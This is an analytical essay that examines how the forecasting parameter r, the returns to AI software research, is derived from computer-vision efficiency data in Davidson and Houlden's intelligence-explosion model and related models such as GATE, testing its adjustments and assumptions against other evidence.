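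For the last adjustment, Davidson and Houlden suppose that AI software is about ten orders of magnitude from the best possible. They assume that each order of magnitude of progress lowers r by a tenth of its starting value, so that r reaches zero at the limit. They allow for three orders of magnitude of progress by 2030, which lowers r from 1.7 to 1.2. In another version of the model, they put today's software 14 orders of magnitude from the limit, which would give an r of about 1.3 after the same progress.

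### Leaving out one step

All five adjustments are multiplications, so their order doesn't matter. Together, the two upward ones multiply the exponent by 2.9, and the three downward ones divide it by 3.4. The final value is close to the vision estimate only because these large corrections nearly cancel.

Davidson and Houlden spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.4 to 3.6, a factor of three on either side of 1.2. The chance that r is above 1 is then ln 3.6 / ln 9, or 58%. The next table leaves out one adjustment at a time and keeps the factor-of-three range:

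| Adjustment left out | Median r | Chance that r is above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 58% |
| More capable AI | 0.60 | 27% |
| Gains after the main training run | 0.83 | 41% |
| Fixed experiment compute | 1.6 | 71% |
| Fixed scale of hardware | 2.1 | 84% |
| Approaching limits | 1.7 | 74% |

The median is above 1 only if both upward adjustments stay in, and one of them has no calculation behind it.

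If r starts at 1.2, the feedback from AI to its own research is weak. With the model's other values at their medians, each doubling of software takes 3.4% less time than the one before, and r falls to 1 when software is a sixth of the way to its limit. The pace of progress then peaks about 10% to 30% above its starting level, depending on how one converts that distance into doublings. Most of the forecast speed-up comes from the separate assumption that full automation immediately makes software progress eight times as fast. The value of r matters more when it is low. At 0.6, the pace would halve after about five doublings.

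Davidson and Houlden also ran a version that starts before full automation, three orders of magnitude further from the limits. It leaves out the last adjustment because the simulation itself covers the approach to those limits. The chance that AI makes at least ten years of progress in one year rises from 17% to 32%, while the chance of at least three years rises only from 56% to 59%.

### Replacing nine months with sixteen

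The fourth adjustment uses vision data again. For years researchers had ever larger computers, and some of the algorithms they found may work only at the new scale. Such gains would end if computers stopped getting larger. Davidson and Houlden reason that Hernandez and Brown's sixteen-month doubling time excludes these gains, because it holds performance fixed, while the nine-month figure includes them. They therefore multiply r by 9/16.

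This replaces the efficiency series and keeps the author series. But the two efficiency studies also differ in their methods and in the years they cover, and part of the gap between their results may be due to chance. If hardware scale explained half of the log gap, the factor would be 0.75 and the final r would be about 1.6.

The sixteen-month figure may also overcorrect. In the retraining experiments, each record-holding network matched AlexNet's accuracy with less compute than the one before, and the last needed only a forty-fourth of AlexNet's compute. But a company with a fixed stock of chips would keep using all of them. If an algorithm saves more at larger scales, its benefit at a forty-fourth of AlexNet's compute understates its benefit at AlexNet's full compute.

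*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) describes a more suitable comparison, which holds training compute constant. In its invented example, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The old algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, which suggests a 3.3-fold gain. But if the company used the new algorithms with only 10^25 operations, the old ones could match the result with 2.5 × 10^25, a 2.5-fold gain. The logarithm of this gain is 24% smaller, so r would be 24% lower too.

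For vision, the equivalent test would be to train a 2022 design with AlexNet's compute and work out how much compute 2012 methods would need to match its accuracy. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

Davidson guesses that the problem is small for AI companies, which probably compare algorithms every few months, before compute has grown much. That reasoning doesn't apply to the nine-month figure, which comes from a single fit to a decade of results. The training compute of leading vision networks grew by a factor of several thousand over that decade, so a large correction could still be right for vision.

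The author series adds a smaller error because it runs to 2022, three years after the efficiency series with the sixteen-month doubling time ends. Using the same years for both series gives a vision exponent of roughly 0.74 to 0.85, depending on when the authors entered the field, and a final r of about 1.1 to 1.25.

The correction should also slow the initial pace of progress. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months, and they don't lengthen this doubling time to account for fixed hardware. If growing hardware inflated past progress by 16/9, software would have doubled every 5.3 months without that growth. After an eightfold speed-up, the first doubling would then take 20 days instead of 11, unless the assumed speed-up already allows for fixed hardware.

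### GATE's figure of 1.25

*GATE* uses the vision estimate to forecast economic growth. Its equation for software is the Jones law of motion with φ in place of β. To get its default φ of 0.32, it divides a λ of 0.4, taken from the Stockfish chess data, by an exponent of 1.25, which it describes as typical of Erdil and colleagues' results across software fields such as vision and chess.

The default φ of 0.32 combines one constant from chess with a rounded ratio from several fields, and uses no measurement of β in vision. With the vision ratio of 1.45, φ would be 0.28, and with the chess ratio of 0.825 it would be 0.48. If efficiency rises tenfold and spending stays constant, growth slows to 48% of its original rate at the default value, 53% at the vision value and 33% at the chess value.

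GATE's return on research spending is lower than the exponent of 1.25, because the model's input is money and its developers assume that 1% more spending buys only about 0.35% more research labour. They multiply 0.4 by 0.35, which gives a λ of 0.14 for money and a ratio λ/φ of 0.44. After a tenfold gain in efficiency, keeping progress at the same speed takes 6.3 times as many researchers, or about 190 times as much money. Converting from labour to money changes the exponent by a factor of almost three, more than the factor of 1.8 between vision and chess.

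GATE's table of defaults lists λ as 0.0625 instead of 0.14, which would lower the ratio to 0.2. The lower value is probably a mistake, because it lies outside the range printed beside it and the model's scale factor θ follows from 0.14. In any case, a ratio below 1 does not rule out accelerating growth in GATE, because hardware and investment can also grow.

GATE's developers also used vision to help set its limit on software. They estimated that a classifier could in principle learn ImageNet with about 10^11 operations, ten orders of magnitude fewer than ViT-Huge/14 used. After weighing this estimate against other rough arguments, they set the default limit at five orders of magnitude above the 2025 level. If Davidson and Houlden used five orders of magnitude instead of the ten they assume, their last adjustment would lower r from 1.7 to about 0.7.

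### Models from 2026

Newer models rely less on the vision figure. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* still averages it with figures for two other fields, which gives a ratio of about 1.4. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and Tadepalli measure research input at AI companies instead of counting vision authors.

Davidson's essay of November 2026, however, still cites Forethought's 2025 model as an example of a forecast in which r determines the outcome, and it offers no new value for r. That model's value of 1.2 comes from the vision data, after five corrections.

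### Training efficiency and running efficiency

The condition that r must exceed 1 applies exactly only to running efficiency, whereas the vision data, as Epoch AI points out, measure training.

The condition can be adapted. Let k be the number of times useful research labour doubles when training efficiency doubles. Research input is then cA^k, and the law of motion becomes

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ c^λ A^(kλ − β)

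Progress accelerates if kλ is larger than β, which means that r must exceed 1/k.

If better training only makes AI cheaper to run, k is probably below 1. In an appendix, Davidson and Houlden draw on DeepMind's Chinchilla study, which worked out how to balance a model's size against its training data. They infer that a fourfold gain in training efficiency makes a model two to four times cheaper to run, which puts k between 0.5 and 1 and the threshold between 1 and 2. The nine-month estimate of 1.45 exceeds the threshold if k is above 0.69, while the sixteen-month estimate of 0.82 is too low throughout this range. If gains in AI capability also count and k is 2, the threshold falls to 0.5 and both estimates exceed it.

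The objection therefore makes acceleration less likely only if we ignore how capable the models are. This reply depends on rather limited evidence that a more capable model is worth several cheaper ones.

Davidson and Houlden argue that r is fairly likely to exceed 1 even without capability gains. They lower 1.4 to about 1 to account for running efficiency, then raise it to between 1 and 2 to account for techniques such as distillation and storing a model's numbers less precisely. They don't apply the three downward adjustments from their main estimate, which would lower the range to between 0.3 and 0.6.

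Vision data also allow a direct measurement of the exponent for running efficiency, without converting from training efficiency. Dividing the 13-month doubling time of the author count by Hernandez and Brown's doubling times for running efficiency, 15 and 13 months, gives exponents of about 0.87 and 1.0, though both come from only a few networks.

### From images to language

The AI systems in these forecasts are developed from language models, and progress in vision may have worked differently. Better training text produced most of the gains in the small language models that Patel and Han trained, and retraining networks on a fixed set of ImageNet pictures cannot measure gains from better data.

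Language models also improve a great deal after their main training run. The factor of 1.45 in Davidson and Houlden's chain implies that such improvements supply about 31% of all doublings, which looks low for some recent years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, were about equally good at predicting text before this later training. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and reasoning. Training efficiency may still have improved over that period, since a later model could reach the same level with less compute.

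The exponent for vision does not look unusually high next to the available estimates for language models. Ho and Whitfill's estimate from paper counts is higher for language (1.89) than for vision (1.26), while the ratios based on company staff are 1.29 for OpenAI and 1.07 for leading laboratories together. The vision figure of 1.45 lies within the range of the language estimates. Those estimates have problems too, so the agreement makes 1.45 a plausible starting point for language models but does not show that the same value applies to them.

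### A sudden jump in research input

Davidson and Houlden begin their forecast with AI that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, so research labour rises 900-fold at once. The number of vision authors grew quickly over a decade, but even at that rate a 900-fold increase would take more than ten years.

The immediate change in speed from such a jump depends on λ and on how much experiments limit the work, not on the exponent r, which describes how far efficiency eventually rises with research. Davidson and Houlden assume that duplication reduces the gains from faster thinking less than the gains from more researchers. With λ at 0.6 and labour's weight at one half, 30 times as many researchers make progress 2.8 times as fast, and thinking 30 times as fast contributes another factor of 5.5, for a combined 15-fold speed-up. The combined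 speed-up would be about 9-fold with λ at 0.3 and 30-fold with λ at 1. The vision data hardly constrain λ, so they allow all of these values.

Other evidence on the jump is also weak. Davidson and Houlden cite a survey in which five AI researchers estimated how much the 900-fold increase would speed up AI progress overall, with answers ranging from 2 to 20 times. For software progress, Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8, which is lower than most of their own estimates, partly because less capable AI may already have made the easier improvements.

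Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, estimates that additional AI labour has already roughly doubled the pace of progress without a compute shortage holding it back. In his view, this rules out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks, but bottlenecks could still appear later. An equation that fits this twofold speed-up may fail for a much larger, 900-fold increase in labour.

### Whether progress is still steady

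Dividing growth rates also assumes that efficiency has been growing at a steady rate. Recent figures from OpenAI cast doubt on this for language models. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the log-perplexity of models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity, also called loss, measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case text from OpenAI's own code.

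*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluator METR, fits two straight lines to these figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

That sevenfold change cannot be used directly in the formula for r, because loss can fall when a company trains with more compute and the same algorithms. Calculating training efficiency would also require knowing the compute used for each model.

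Timing may also distort growth-rate ratios. The forum writer gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up its main training runs for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, a ratio for 2022 to 2025 would be too low and one for 2026 too high. Averaged over the whole period, loss fell by roughly 0.05 a year, about twice the earlier rate. Ord suspects a measurement artefact, according to Mowshowitz, who doubts this but notes that OpenAI tested the models on only a small amount of text.

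Measures of what finished models can do show a change in trend at a different time. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on an index that combines many tests began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up in three of four measures, around the time companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Much of that change would not show up in loss because, as Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, loss does not depend on the reinforcement-learning stage of training.

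Neither kind of measure therefore supports a constant rate for language models. The implication for r depends on the cause. Davidson attributes the recent speed-up partly to AI doing more of the research and partly to progress becoming easier, as it did with reinforcement learning. If AI labour is responsible and the input series counts only people, the ratio overstates r. If a new method made progress easier, θ rose in the law of motion, and the ratio can rise temporarily without any change in λ or β. Davidson instead treats easier progress as modest evidence that the returns to research are higher than he had thought. That would be right only if such discoveries continue as research effort grows.
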